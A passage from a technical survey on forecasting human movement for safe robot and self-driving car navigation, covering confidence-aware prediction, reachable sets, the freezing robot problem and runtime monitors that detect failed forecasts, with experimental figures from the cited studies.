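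In a laboratory, two quadcopters flew around two volunteers who had to pass each other to reach their goals. The forecasts widened as the volunteers passed, and one quadcopter waited until a volunteer had gone by. The forecasts then narrowed and both quadcopters finished their flights. The researchers had predicted this behaviour, but this was a demonstration, not a controlled comparison.

They also simulated five robots and ten pedestrians in a 25 by 20 metre area of the Berkeley campus. All the robots reached their goals safely, the last one after 98 seconds. The simulated pedestrians moved away from robots that came near, which made the robots' task easier. Forecasting each person took about 0.15 seconds, so one computer would need about 1.5 seconds to forecast all ten in turn. That would leave little time to use the forecasts, which looked only two seconds ahead. Running the calculations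 in parallel would avoid most of that delay.

### Highways, inattentive people and faster forecasts

*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) applies the idea to cars. It tests confidence-aware forecasts on recorded highway traffic and on simulated cut-ins, in which a car suddenly moves into the lane ahead.

In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025), beta again describes the person. It is 1 if the person is concerned about the danger from the robot and 0 if they are not, and the robot updates the probability of each value using Bayes' rule. The predicted actions depend on the robot's position as well as the person's. The model therefore doesn't assume that people never react to the robot, but its forecasts depend on how well it models those reactions.

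Slow forecasting has been another obstacle. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out that robots in earlier demonstrations had to move slowly because the forecasts took so long. Their software simulates 8,192 copies of the person instead of calculating a probability for every position in the room. Each copy receives a beta and a goal, drawn at random according to the current belief, and then takes random steps according to the Boltzmann formula. The software counts how many copies end up in each part of the room and smooths the result.

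A graphics processor can move all the copies at the same time. A ten-step forecast for one person took about 0.008 seconds, or roughly 125 forecasts a second. That is about 29 times faster than compiled code on an ordinary processor, which took 0.229 seconds. The 300-fold improvement that Lu and colleagues report is relative to uncompiled Python code on the same ordinary processor.

They tested the method on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, with up to five people walking between goals. With one planner, the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. With another, which replanned 30 times a second, it reached 1.1 metres per second, more than four times the top speed that Fisac and colleagues allowed in each direction.

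The safety rules were looser, however. The planners penalised a position only if its collision probability reached 10%, ten times the earlier threshold. The software combined several people's forecasts by taking the highest probability at each position. Two people who each had an 8% chance of being at a position would therefore count as an 8% risk, although the chance that at least one was there would be about 15% if they moved independently. If the slower planner could not find a collision-free path in time, the robot continued on its previous path.

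The robot was also too cautious at first, because the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues solved this by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera detected as standing still. The robot could then get through the room, but the forecast became overconfident in a new way. If someone standing still suddenly hurries off, the software will have just given that movement a probability of almost zero, and the forecast can widen only after the camera detects the movement.

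Lu and colleagues report several near-misses, without saying how many, and attribute them to inaccurate tracking and to differences between the model and people's real behaviour. They also saw people change course in response to the robot, a reaction the model does not include. They suggest adding FaSTrack to improve safety. Its tracking bound would account for the robot straying from its planned path, but would not correct a wrong forecast of where a person is going.

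## Planning for every position the person could reach

A planner can keep the robot away from everywhere a person could reach, without predicting where the person wants to go. A reachable set contains every position the person could occupy by a given time under a stated set of allowed movements. The full reachable set allows every direction and every speed up to a limit. Computing it doesn't require a list of goals or recordings, so a missing goal or an unfamiliar scene can't make it too narrow.

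### The reachable set of a walker

Suppose a person starts at position $x_0$, can turn instantly and can walk at any speed up to $v$. By time $t$, they could be anywhere in the disc

$$\lVert x - x_0\rVert \le vt$$

At 1 metre per second, the disc has a radius of 3 metres after 3 seconds and covers about 28 square metres.

For something that moves in a more complicated way, such as a car, engineers can use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which finds the edge of the set by solving a differential equation. They describe the set with a function $V(x,t)$ that is negative inside it, zero on its edge and positive outside:

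$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \nabla V \cdot f(x,u) = 0$$

Here $f(x,u)$ is the velocity that movement $u$ produces, and $\nabla V$ points straight out of the set. The maximum selects the movement that expands the set fastest. For the walker, that movement is walking outwards at full speed, and the solution is $V = \lVert x - x_0\rVert - vt$, which gives the same disc.

Avoiding every position the person could reach can leave the robot no path. Suppose a person who can move at up to 1 metre per second is in the middle of a room 5 metres square, and the person and the robot each have a radius of 0.2 metres. To rule out a collision for 3 seconds, the robot's centre has to end up more than 3.4 metres from where the person started. Even in a corner, it can only get about 3.25 metres away.

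A slow robot can have the same problem in open space. If its top speed is 0.5 metres per second and it starts less than 1.9 metres from the person, they could catch it within 3 seconds even if it moves directly away.

The full reachable set can also be too small, because it depends on the assumed speed limit. Someone who breaks into a run at 3 metres per second could be 9 metres away after 3 seconds, far outside the walker's disc. Raising the limit to allow for this would make the disc nine times larger.

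### The freezing robot problem

A robot that finds no safe path may stop or make a needless and possibly unsafe detour. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. It also affects planners that use probabilistic forecasts, because the forecasts can cover all the free space in a crowd.

Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that more accurate forecasts keep a robot from freezing only up to a certain crowd density. Even if the planner knows exactly where each person will walk, every extra person leaves the robot the same amount of free space or less, so its best path can't improve. With enough people, their paths fill the area and no free path remains. Uncertain forecasts take up more space than exact ones, so they make the robot freeze in smaller crowds.

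A few people can be enough to make a robot freeze. If they block a corridor by walking shoulder to shoulder, a planner that treats their paths as fixed will find no way through, even if they would move apart for the robot.

The argument depends on the assumption that people will walk the same paths whatever the robot does. A forecast that included their reactions could show a gap opening as the robot approached. Trautman's solution is to forecast the robot and the people together, treating the robot as one more member of the crowd. His software starts with a separate forecast for each of them, then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

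$$1 - \alpha\, e^{-d^2/2h^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets how much space they keep and $\alpha$ sets how strongly they avoid each other. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of $h$ and 0.87 at $2h$. Combinations in which everyone moves aside a little therefore become more likely than those in which someone collides. The robot follows its own part of the most likely combination.

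Trautman considered assuming that everyone would give way to the robot, but rejected this because it would make the robot aggressive and potentially dangerous.

### Whether people make room

Trautman tested this in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, where a wheeled robot tried to travel 6 metres through the crowd at up to 0.3 metres per second. Overhead cameras tracked the diners. Trautman followed the robot, and if it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding a collision, he stopped it and counted the run as unsafe.

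| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, several possible goals per person | 126 | 63% |
| Joint forecast, one goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Joint forecast, several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |

The planner with the joint forecast did better than the one with separate forecasts, even though it modeled each person more crudely. This suggests that allowing for cooperation mattered more than forecasting individuals precisely.

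The comparison somewhat overstates the difference because the planner with separate forecasts happened to face denser crowds. If the best joint planner had faced the same mix of densities and kept its failure rate at each density, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, still only half the rate for separate forecasts. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all of these planners failed consistently.

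Many of the unsafe runs with separate forecasts involved walls, and excessive caution contributed to the danger. The robot planned as if nobody would make room for it, so it tried to creep around the edge of the area, but it couldn't steer accurately enough to do so safely.

Most diners were probably willing to let the robot through, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who are not. Trautman argues that the forecast would correct itself, because as the robot approached someone who wasn't moving aside, its observations would outweigh the assumption that the person would move. In one run, a diner deliberately kept in front of the robot as it was starting up. The robot stopped moving forward and turned on the spot, looking for a gap. But this robot could stop from full speed in about half a second, so wrongly expecting cooperation did very little harm.

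### A driver who does not give way

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, tested the same assumption in simulated encounters between a self-driving car and a human-driven one. Their safety monitor lets the planner drive until a collision becomes hard to avoid, then takes over and steers or brakes.

The monitor uses a backward reachable tube, which contains every combination of positions, directions and speeds from which the robot could not be sure of avoiding a collision in the next two seconds, even with its best manoeuvre. The robot can keep heading for its goal as long as it can still be sure of avoiding a collision in that time. But the full tube covers everything the other driver's car can physically do, including steering straight at the robot, so the monitor often takes over needlessly.

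To shrink the tube, the software models the encounter as a game in which each driver has their own aims. The leader chooses a path expecting the other driver to adapt, and the follower makes room. The human driver's role is uncertain, so the software stores a probability for each combination of role and beta, and updates these probabilities from the movements of the human's car. It then drops very unlikely future paths, finds the most extreme acceleration and steering in those that remain, and looks up a tube calculated for those limits. If the driver fits neither role, the estimate of beta falls, the dropped paths become likely enough to be included again, and the tube grows back towards its full size.

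The override rates in the table reflect how often the monitor took over. Each is an average over 20 encounters.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full tube | Roundabout, adjusted tube | Lane change, full tube | Lane change, adjusted tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the game model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

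The robot never collided in these tests, but each result comes from only 20 encounters, which is too few to rule out a true collision rate of 10%.

Tian and colleagues then removed beta, so that the software always relied on the game model. The robot collided in 25% of its encounters with the distracted driver at the roundabout. The override rate fell to 11.3 because the monitor had excluded the actions the driver was taking. Expecting people to make room was therefore dangerous unless the robot also checked whether this driver was doing so.

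Keeping beta but removing the game caused the opposite problem. The robot didn't collide, but the override rate with a driver willing to make room was 24.7, about the same as with the full tube. The simpler model assumed that people ignore the robot, so a driver who slowed down for it seemed unpredictable and beta stayed low.

The distracted driver was a fairly easy case because they kept the same acceleration and steering, giving the software steady evidence that its model was wrong. The tests didn't include a driver who started to give way and then accelerated. Such a driver would probably be harder to handle, because the software would already have shrunk the tube based on good evidence of cooperation.

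Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adjusted tube flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the full tube, but still flagged some. Human drivers evidently accept situations that even the less cautious monitor would prevent.

### Dropping only the unlikely actions

Bansal and colleagues shrink the reachable set for a pedestrian without assuming that the person will react to the robot. Their software drops every action that the model finds very unlikely and treats all the others as equally possible. The allowed actions are

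$$\mathcal{U}(z) = \{u : P(u \mid z) \ge \delta\}$$

where $\delta$ is the threshold and $z$ combines the person's position with the robot's belief about their goal. The software has to track both because each imagined step would change both. If the person stepped towards goal A, the robot would believe more strongly in A, and this would change which actions it allowed next. The software follows every allowed sequence of steps and collects all the positions they lead to.

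With two possible goals, the calculation has three dimensions, two for the person's position and one for the probability of the first goal. It produces a set of positions the person could reach, without probabilities, so the planner has to avoid the whole set and can't accept a 1% risk in one part of it.

#### The person who walks between two goals

In a simulation by Bansal and colleagues, the model included only two possible goals for the person, who instead walked to a place midway between them. The Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the positions straight ahead, and the robot collided with the person. With the new method, the robot went around the person safely.

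To help explain the difference, suppose the goals are far away, one 45 degrees to the left and the other 45 degrees to the right, and the predictor assigns them equal probability. As in the original model, the person's heading varies around the direction of the goal with a standard deviation of 45 degrees.

The Bayesian predictor assumes that the person is going to one goal or the other. If they walk at one metre per second and their heading varies independently every tenth of a second, the forecast after 3 seconds has two clusters, centred about 1.6 metres to either side of the straight path. Each has a sideways standard deviation of 0.26 metres, so someone who walked straight ahead would be about six standard deviations from the centre of either cluster.

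Yet no single step straight ahead is unlikely. The model gives that heading a probability density of 0.31 per radian, slightly more than the 0.29 for heading directly to either goal. With a threshold of 0.2, the software allows every heading within about 78 degrees of straight ahead. Steps straight ahead fit both goals equally well, so they don't change the belief about which goal the person is heading for, and the software keeps allowing them. The reachable set therefore includes the person's true position.

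Bansal and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, which drove around a walking participant. A motion-capture system measured the person's position 200 times a second. The researchers report that the robot coped with the unlisted goal without being too cautious. But they give no distances, travel times or number of runs, so the demonstration doesn't show how reliable the method is.

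#### When the method still fails

An action counts as likely if its probability is at least $\delta$. Bansal and colleagues state that if every action that is likely for the person's true goal is also likely under the robot's current belief, the set is wide enough to contain every position the person could reach through those actions. The robot doesn't need the right probabilities, but it must be able to tell likely actions from unlikely ones.

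A confident belief in the wrong goal can break this condition. Suppose the robot in the example is 99% sure the person is going to the right-hand goal. The density for heading to the left-hand goal then falls to about 0.07, so a threshold of 0.2 removes that heading. If the person is going left, the set leaves out their most likely path.

The method can also fail when the person's goal is missing from the software's list. The unlisted place between the two goals caused no trouble because the first steps towards it were plausible for both. But if the person turned round to fetch a forgotten bag, that heading would have a density of only about 0.006 in the example. The software would drop it at any threshold above that, and the robot could plan a path directly behind the person.

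Even when the goal and belief are right, the condition gives no guarantee for actions that are unlikely for that goal, such as a stumble. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these actions, but as the threshold approaches zero, the set grows into the full reachable set and the robot may freeze again.

### How long a robot may have to stay cautious

The same calculation can show how long a robot might need to recognise what a person is doing. Bansal and colleagues modelled someone who either walked straight, with small variations in heading, or moved in random directions. The robot started out 90% sure that the person was moving randomly. They calculated how long the robot would take to become 90% sure that the person was walking straight, when that was true.

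The shortest time was 3.2 seconds, for a person who walked exactly straight. The longest was 11.2 seconds, for someone who walked about 15 degrees to one side, the least informative heading the calculation allowed.

These times measure how long a robot that starts out cautious takes to learn that it can be less cautious, rather than how long a confident robot takes to detect danger. A delay is therefore safe but inefficient. A person walking at one metre per second covers about 11 metres in 11.2 seconds, so the robot might stay cautious for the whole encounter.

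The robot's starting assumptions can greatly affect how quickly it learns what a person prefers. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated software that learned how strongly a person in a bookshop favored a direct route over keeping away from the shelves. If it started out assuming that the person mainly wanted to avoid obstacles, it needed at least 4.7 seconds to learn that they were mainly heading for a goal. People had to walk around shelves to reach the goal, so someone heading for it at first looked like someone avoiding obstacles. With a better starting value, the software could learn any other preference in under 2.2 seconds if the person's movements were as informative as possible.

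### Widening a neural predictor's forecasts

Nakamura and Bansal applied reachable sets to Trajectron++, the neural predictor described earlier, which here forecast the movements of human-driven cars. For each moment in the next 3 seconds, it gives a Gaussian forecast of the other driver's acceleration and steering, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The software divides the covariance by beta:

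$$u \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu, \tfrac{1}{\beta}\Sigma\right)$$

A beta of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. The lowest value they allowed, 0.03, makes its standard deviation about 5.8 times larger.

A Gaussian never reaches zero, so the software has to cut it off before computing a reachable set. Nakamura and Bansal kept only the central 7.5% of the probability for each control. That range extends only 0.09 standard deviations either side of the mean at full confidence, and 0.54 of the original standard deviations at the lowest confidence. The original forecast puts about 59% of its probability outside even the wider range.

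The sets are still fairly large because they include paths where the driver holds the most extreme acceleration and steering in the range for all 3 seconds. Nakamura and Bansal chose 7.5% so that the sets would resemble those produced by drawing random paths from the original predictor. This choice may be practical, but it doesn't guarantee that the sets contain any particular share of what drivers do.

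#### Looking up the sets in advance

Each change in beta changes the set, and computing a new one is usually too slow while driving. Nakamura and Bansal therefore treat the limits on acceleration and steering as extra dimensions and compute the sets for a range of limits beforehand. This gives the problem 14 dimensions. Standard methods use a grid and can usually handle about six dimensions. With 50 points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid has about 16 billion points, and a 14-dimensional one has about $6 \times 10^{23}$.

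They used DeepReach, which trains a neural network to approximate the solution without a grid. The car can then check a planned path against the right set in about 0.004 seconds, but an approximate solution doesn't carry the guarantee of an exact one.

#### The U-turn and the stop sign

Nakamura and Bansal tested the method on two scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset. In both, a simulated self-driving car approached a junction at 21 metres per second (about 47 mph), and its planner's only options were to keep going or brake.

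In one scene, a human-driven car pulled out from a standstill in the right-hand lane and made a U-turn. Trajectron++ had predicted that it would stay still or move slowly. In the other, a driver went past a stop sign. Because the surrounding cars were stationary, Trajectron++ had predicted that this driver would wait too.

| Scene | Distance to stop line when danger detected, with beta | Distance without beta |
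|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 52.46 metres | 10.49 metres |
| Stop sign | 47.8 metres | 5.83 metres |

Without beta, the car braked as hard as it could, at 10 metres per second squared, and collided in both scenes. At that rate, a car needs $21^2/(2 \times 10)$, or about 22 metres, to stop from 21 metres per second, so it could not stop before the line. It would have crossed the line at about 15 metres per second in the U-turn scene and 18 in the stop-sign scene. With beta, it stopped in time by braking at 4.2 metres per second squared in the U-turn scene and 4.61 in the stop-sign scene. One caption in the paper gives 37.3 metres instead of 47.8 for the stop-sign scene, but a deceleration of 4.61 matches 47.8.

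In both scenes, beta brought the detection forward by about 42 metres, or 2 seconds at that speed. The recordings have a frame only every half second, so the difference is four frames.

This is limited evidence for the method, and none of it concerns pedestrians. Nakamura and Bansal looked for unusual scenes in which the predictor was likely to fail, and hand-tuned the lower limit on beta until the car was safe in these same two scenes without being too cautious. The exact limit may not matter much for detecting danger, since in the U-turn scene it mainly affected how soon confidence recovered, and confidence fell equally sharply with every value they tried. They don't report how often the wider sets would make the car brake for drivers behaving normally.

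## Detecting a failed prediction while the robot is moving

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the predictor during operation and raises an alarm when the predictor fails. Unlike inferred confidence and reachable sets, it does not change the forecast that the planner uses. Engineers can often add a monitor without retraining the predictor, but they also have to decide what the robot should do when the alarm goes off.

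### Three signals of a failed prediction

A monitor can measure how unfamiliar the predictor's input is, how improbable the person's movement was under the forecast, or how much worse the robot's plan has become than the forecast implied. In the earlier example, a man steps into the road to get round scaffolding. If the predictor's input includes the surroundings, an unfamiliar-input alarm can go off while he is still walking straight ahead. An improbable-movement alarm can't go off until he steps into the road. An alarm based on the robot's plan goes off only if that step makes the plan worse, for example because the robot was about to drive through that part of the road.

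*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) uses a learned model's forecasts to measure improbable movement in everyday traffic. One of its measures, surprisal, is $-\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the forecast's probability density at the position $x$ that the road user reached. Another, Bayesian surprise, measures how much new observations change the model's beliefs. Model confidence (beta) is a continuous alarm of this kind, since it falls as a person's steps become less probable.

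### Why only some errors matter

Farid and colleagues illustrate the difference between harmful and harmless errors with a car that a robot predicts will stay in its own lane. A right turn into the robot's lane makes the robot's plan dangerous, while a left turn away from the robot leaves the plan as safe as before or safer. The prediction is wrong in both cases, and the two turns may be equally improbable, so an alarm based only on probability can't distinguish the dangerous turn from the harmless one.

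A task-relevant failure is a prediction error that makes the robot's plan worse or less safe. A pedestrian who turns unexpectedly may cause one by stepping into the road, but not by entering a shop doorway.

Harmless errors can still be informative. If a woman turns away from the robot when the model predicted she would go straight, the model may also be wrong about her next turn. A monitor that reacts only to cost ignores this evidence, whereas beta would fall after either turn.

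### The quantile detector

The monitor that Farid and colleagues built for task-relevant failures reuses the planner's own calculations. Many planners give each candidate path a cost, which is higher for paths that are less safe or make less progress. The detector works in four steps:

1. The predictor draws $M$ possible future paths for each nearby road user.
2. For each of these paths, the planner computes what its own plan would cost at each future moment.
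3. When one of those moments arrives, the detector computes the cost again from the positions the robot has observed.
4. If the observed cost is at least as high as $M-n$ of the $M$ predicted costs, the detector raises an alarm and identifies the road user responsible.

The designer chooses $n$. A small value means that the observed cost must be higher than almost all the predicted ones.

In the tests, the cost had seven terms, including distance to other road users, distance to the goal and passenger comfort. The time-to-collision term starts to rise when two road users would collide within 3 seconds at their current speeds and headings. The cost can therefore rise when a road user turns towards the robot, before the two are close. Because the planner has already computed the predicted costs, the detector adds less than 0.1 milliseconds of computation.

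#### Why the two error bounds add up to one

Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an observed cost in the top share $p$ of the costs that the forecast implies, such as the top 5%. The detector doesn't know exactly where the top 5% begins, so it estimates the cutoff from the $M$ samples. By chance, more or fewer than 5% of the samples may lie above the cutoff. This gives the bounds

$$\text{false alarms} \le \sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}, \qquad \text{misses} \le \sum_{i=n+1}^{M}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}$$

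A false alarm can happen only if the detector's threshold is too low, which requires $n$ or fewer samples above the true cutoff. A miss can happen only if the threshold is too high, which requires more than $n$ samples above the cutoff. Every set of samples has either at most $n$ above the cutoff or more than $n$, so the bounds on the probabilities of the two errors add up to one.

With 100 samples and a top share of 5%, setting $n$ to 1 limits the false alarm rate to 3.7%, but the miss rate can be as high as 96.3%. Raising $n$ to 9 lowers the limit on the miss rate to 2.8% and raises the limit on the false alarm rate to 97.2%.

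These figures describe only the hardest case, in which the observed cost is almost exactly at the cutoff. If the observed cost is far above every predicted cost, the detector will raise an alarm whichever samples it drew. Farid and colleagues attribute the trade-off to their analysis, not to the detector, which had low rates of both errors in their tests.

#### The test on 2,568 forecasts

The researchers tested the method on 260 scenarios from nuPlan, a driving dataset whose simulator lets other road users react to the robot's car. Trajectron++ supplied the forecasts. The scenarios contained 2,568 prediction horizons, each covering one forecast and the seconds that followed. The researchers labelled each horizon by hand, comparing plots of the predicted and actual paths without using the planner's costs or the forecast's probabilities. They marked 3.5% of the horizons, or about 90, as task-relevant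 failures.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. The last column is calculated from the error rates and the 3.5% share of failures.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms | Misses | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile detector | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Cost test using some time steps | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% | 16% |
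| Cost test using all time steps | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% | 23% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% | 15% |
| Reachable set | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% | 12% |
| Probability under the forecast | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% | 6% |

The quantile detector caught about 83 of the 90 failures, but it also raised about 208 false alarms among the 2,478 harmless cases, so only about 28% of its alarms were real. That proportion would be lower in traffic where failures are rarer. If failures made up 0.35% of cases instead of 3.5%, and the error rates stayed the same, about 4% of alarms would be real. The error rates might also be worse in a new test, because the researchers chose each detector's threshold using these results.

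The probability-based alarm did so badly probably in part because it used a fixed threshold on the forecast's density. A wide forecast gives a low density to every position, including the most likely one. With a standard deviation of 2 metres in both directions, the density at the centre is about 0.04 per square metre. With a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, the density two standard deviations from the centre is about 0.34. A fixed threshold between these values would raise an alarm for a person at the centre of the wide forecast, but not for one who was two standard deviations from the centre of the narrow forecast.

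#### Why the 5% limit on misses failed

Farid and colleagues also used their formulas to set the detector without any test data. The version designed to miss fewer than 5% of anomalies missed 13.9% of the labelled failures and had a false alarm rate of 4.2%. The version designed to limit false alarms to 5% had a false alarm rate of 3.4% but missed 28.8% of the labelled failures.

The limit on misses applies only to costs in the top 5% of those the forecast implied. The people labelling the plots judged for themselves which errors were harmful, and they marked many cases in which the cost was below that top 5%. The detector in the table that missed 7.9% works roughly as if the top 35% of costs were anomalies. Farid and colleagues add that the small number of failures contributed to the discrepancy. With about 90 failures, a 13.9% miss rate means 12 or 13 cases.

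In the missed failures shown as examples, the forecasts were wrong but wide enough to allow for high costs. The detector is more sensitive when the forecast is narrow, so it is better suited to detecting overconfidence than danger in general. A planner can choose a risky path even when a wide forecast covers the risk, and the detector would not raise an alarm.

Combining four detectors still meant trading missed failures against false alarms. When any one detector could trigger the alarm, it missed 8.7% of failures, with 15.2% false alarms. Requiring all four to agree cut false alarms to 1.5% but missed 61.6% of failures.

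The researchers also ran the detectors on 3,890 prediction horizons recorded while people were driving, none of which involved a collision. The probability-based alarm flagged 58.5% of them, and the quantile detector flagged 5 to 6%. The quantile detector flagged one case, missed by the reachable-set detector, in which a pedestrian near a crosswalk was forecast to stand still but moved quickly towards the car.

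### Regret and the best action in hindsight

The quantile detector compares what happened with what the forecast implied, so its alarms depend on the quality of the forecast. Nakamura and colleagues instead measure the robot's regret, which is the difference in reward between the best action it could have taken, given how people actually moved, and the action it took. They assume the planner chooses well when its forecasts are right, so they treat high regret as a sign that a wrong forecast led to a bad decision.

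Reward differences can be hard to compare between situations. In the simulated crash mentioned earlier, the car changed lanes because it expected a stranded truck to drive off. In another simulation, it swerved sharply to avoid traffic at a junction. The reward difference was 11.4 for the crash and 11.7 for the swerve, so the two were about equally bad when measured by ordinary regret.

Nakamura and colleagues therefore replace rewards with probabilities:

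$$\text{Regret} = \max_{a} P(a \mid \text{what people did}) - P(\hat a \mid \text{what people did})$$

where $\hat a$ is the robot's actual action and $P$ gives more probability to actions that the planner would prefer if it knew how people would move. If braking had a probability of 70% in hindsight and the lane change that the car made had 10%, the regret would be 0.6. With this measure, the collision scored 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

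The measure also works for planners that have no explicit reward, such as the network that controlled the wheeled robot. In three illustrative runs, regret was 0.31 when the robot hit the pedestrian, 0.05 when the forecast was wrong but harmless, and 0.08 when it was right. Three runs are too few to set an alarm threshold.

This form of regret can't give a warning while the robot is moving, because calculating it requires knowing what people did after the robot chose its action. Nakamura and colleagues used it to search 96 recorded simulations, each 20 seconds long, for the 20 with the highest regret. Only 35% of those were also among the 20 with the largest displacement errors. In one scenario with a large displacement error, the car had repeatedly mispredicted a distant vehicle that did not affect it.

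The quantile detector flagged all 96 scenarios. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the simulated drivers behaved so differently from those in the predictor's training data that the expected rewards no longer resembled the actual ones. If so, distribution shift can make the detector useless by causing constant alarms. But the comparison is harsh, because one alarm in 20 seconds was enough to flag a scenario. If the detector made 40 independent checks per scenario, each with a 4% chance of a false alarm, it would flag about 80% of harmless scenarios.

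The researchers then retrained part of the predictor on selected scenarios and tested it on others. Training on the 20 scenarios with the highest regret reduced the total collision cost in difficult test scenarios from 10.8 to 3.8. Training on 20 random scenarios reduced it to 7.2, and training on all 76 available scenarios reduced it to 1.2. This suggests that regret is a good way to choose training data when there is too much to use. But only three test scenarios were difficult, and average regret in them was 0.016 with either set of 20.

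### Detecting unfamiliar movement from the past

De Vita and colleagues designed a detector that doesn't need to wait for a forecast to turn out wrong. It splits the track that the robot has already observed into two halves and tests how well a network can forecast the second half from the first. The network reuses the predictor's encoder, which summarises a track, and the researchers train only a new decoder to forecast the second half from the summary of the first.

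They found that the size of the error barely distinguished unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones. Their score is based on the gradient, which measures how sharply the error would change if the numbers entering the decoder's last layer changed slightly:

$$S = \lVert \nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{past}} \rVert$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}$ is the error in forecasting the second half of the track and $h$ is the input to the last layer. De Vita and colleagues interpret a large gradient as a sign that the network's internal summary would have to change a lot to fit the track.

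This score reached an AUROC of 71% on the *Shifts* data. The best existing method in the comparison reached 56.8%. The error alone reached 51.0%, about the same as guessing. An AUROC of 71% means that a familiar scene has a higher score than an unfamiliar one 29% of the time, so the detector would be a poor trigger for emergency braking.

The researchers also removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data of another driving dataset, Argoverse, and used the removed movements as unfamiliar cases. The AUROC was between 70% and 79%. But the unfamiliar movements often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of the result on *Shifts*. De Vita and colleagues attribute the reversal to poor training after they removed so much data. An alarm triggered by large gradients would therefore often have flagged familiar movements and missed unfamiliar ones.

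A test in a highway simulator compared the score one second before impact in 1,000 episodes that ended in a collision with scores from 1,000 safe episodes. The AUROC was 99.9% for merging, 96.1% for junctions and 95.8% for roundabouts. Each score took 3 or 4 milliseconds to compute. These results are much better than those on recorded traffic, but half the simulated episodes ended in a collision, a far higher share than on any real road. The detector may also have recognised the dangerous positions that precede a crash rather than a bad forecast.

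None of these tests involved pedestrians. A score based on past movement also can't detect a change that hasn't begun. If a woman has walked normally for five seconds and is about to turn into the road, her movement so far gives no reason for an alarm.

### Accumulating evidence over several errors

A single large error may be chance, while a run of moderate ones may mean that conditions have changed. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted a standard method for detecting such changes, called CUSUM. After each forecast error $e_t$, the monitor updates a running total:

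$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

where $f(e_t)$ is the probability density of that error in familiar conditions and $g(e_t)$ is its density in unfamiliar ones. Small errors reduce the total and large ones increase it. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

If each error after a change adds 0.5 on average, a threshold of 4 takes about eight errors to reach and a threshold of 8 takes about 16. The average time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with the threshold, so a somewhat longer delay can prevent many false alarms.

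In ordinary traffic, prediction errors alternate between low and high periods even when nothing unfamiliar is happening, which complicates detection. The monitor estimates which kind of period it is in and adjusts its threshold. In one simulation, it detected a change after 11.2 steps, compared with 18.7 without this adjustment, and raised fewer false alarms. In another test, the delay was 8.2 steps when the monitor was given the distribution of errors after the change and 12.4 when it was not. At ten steps a second, 12.4 steps would be about 1.2 seconds.

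The real delay may be longer, because the average error of a 3-second forecast isn't known until the 3 seconds have passed. A monitor could check the first part of each forecast sooner, but a person's first few steps may reveal little about where they are going.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes a later monitor that compares the distribution of pairs of successive prediction errors with the distribution in familiar data. This doesn't require knowing what errors will look like after a change. The monitor's AUROC was 0.93 on highway recordings, 0.89 in mixed urban traffic and 0.84 in dense, unstructured traffic in Beijing. With a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar cases in Beijing, it also flagged 39% of the familiar ones.

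Failed predictions seem particularly difficult to detect in areas with many pedestrians. Guo and Su estimated a 91% chance of switching between low and high errors at each step there, compared with 15% for cars following one another on a highway. The two levels of error also overlap, so Guo and Su rate detection in these areas as hard.

The monitor collects errors in blocks of 50 before checking for a change. At ten errors a second, it would check every five seconds, far too slow to respond to one person turning into the robot's path. It could still detect that snow or an unfamiliar district has made the predictor less reliable. Both monitors have been tested only on artificial changes, made by slightly altering recorded tracks, so the results don't show how well they would detect a person doing something new.

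### Whether the alarm comes early enough

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) defines lead time as the time between an alarm and the failure it warns of. A late alarm may count as a success in an accuracy test even if the robot has no time to act on it.

The stopping-distance formula given earlier applies if its delay includes both the time to detect that the forecast has failed, $t_{\text{detect}}$, and the time to begin braking, $t_{\text{respond}}$. The table shows how far a car at 10 metres per second (22 mph) and a drone at 2 metres per second would travel from the moment the person deviates from the forecast until the vehicle stops. The distances are based on a response time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared for the car and 3 for the drone. The gentler braking in the table is 2 metres per second squared, the limit of the planner that Farid and colleagues used. The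 longer detection delays are close to the best and worst in the simulated bookstore described earlier.

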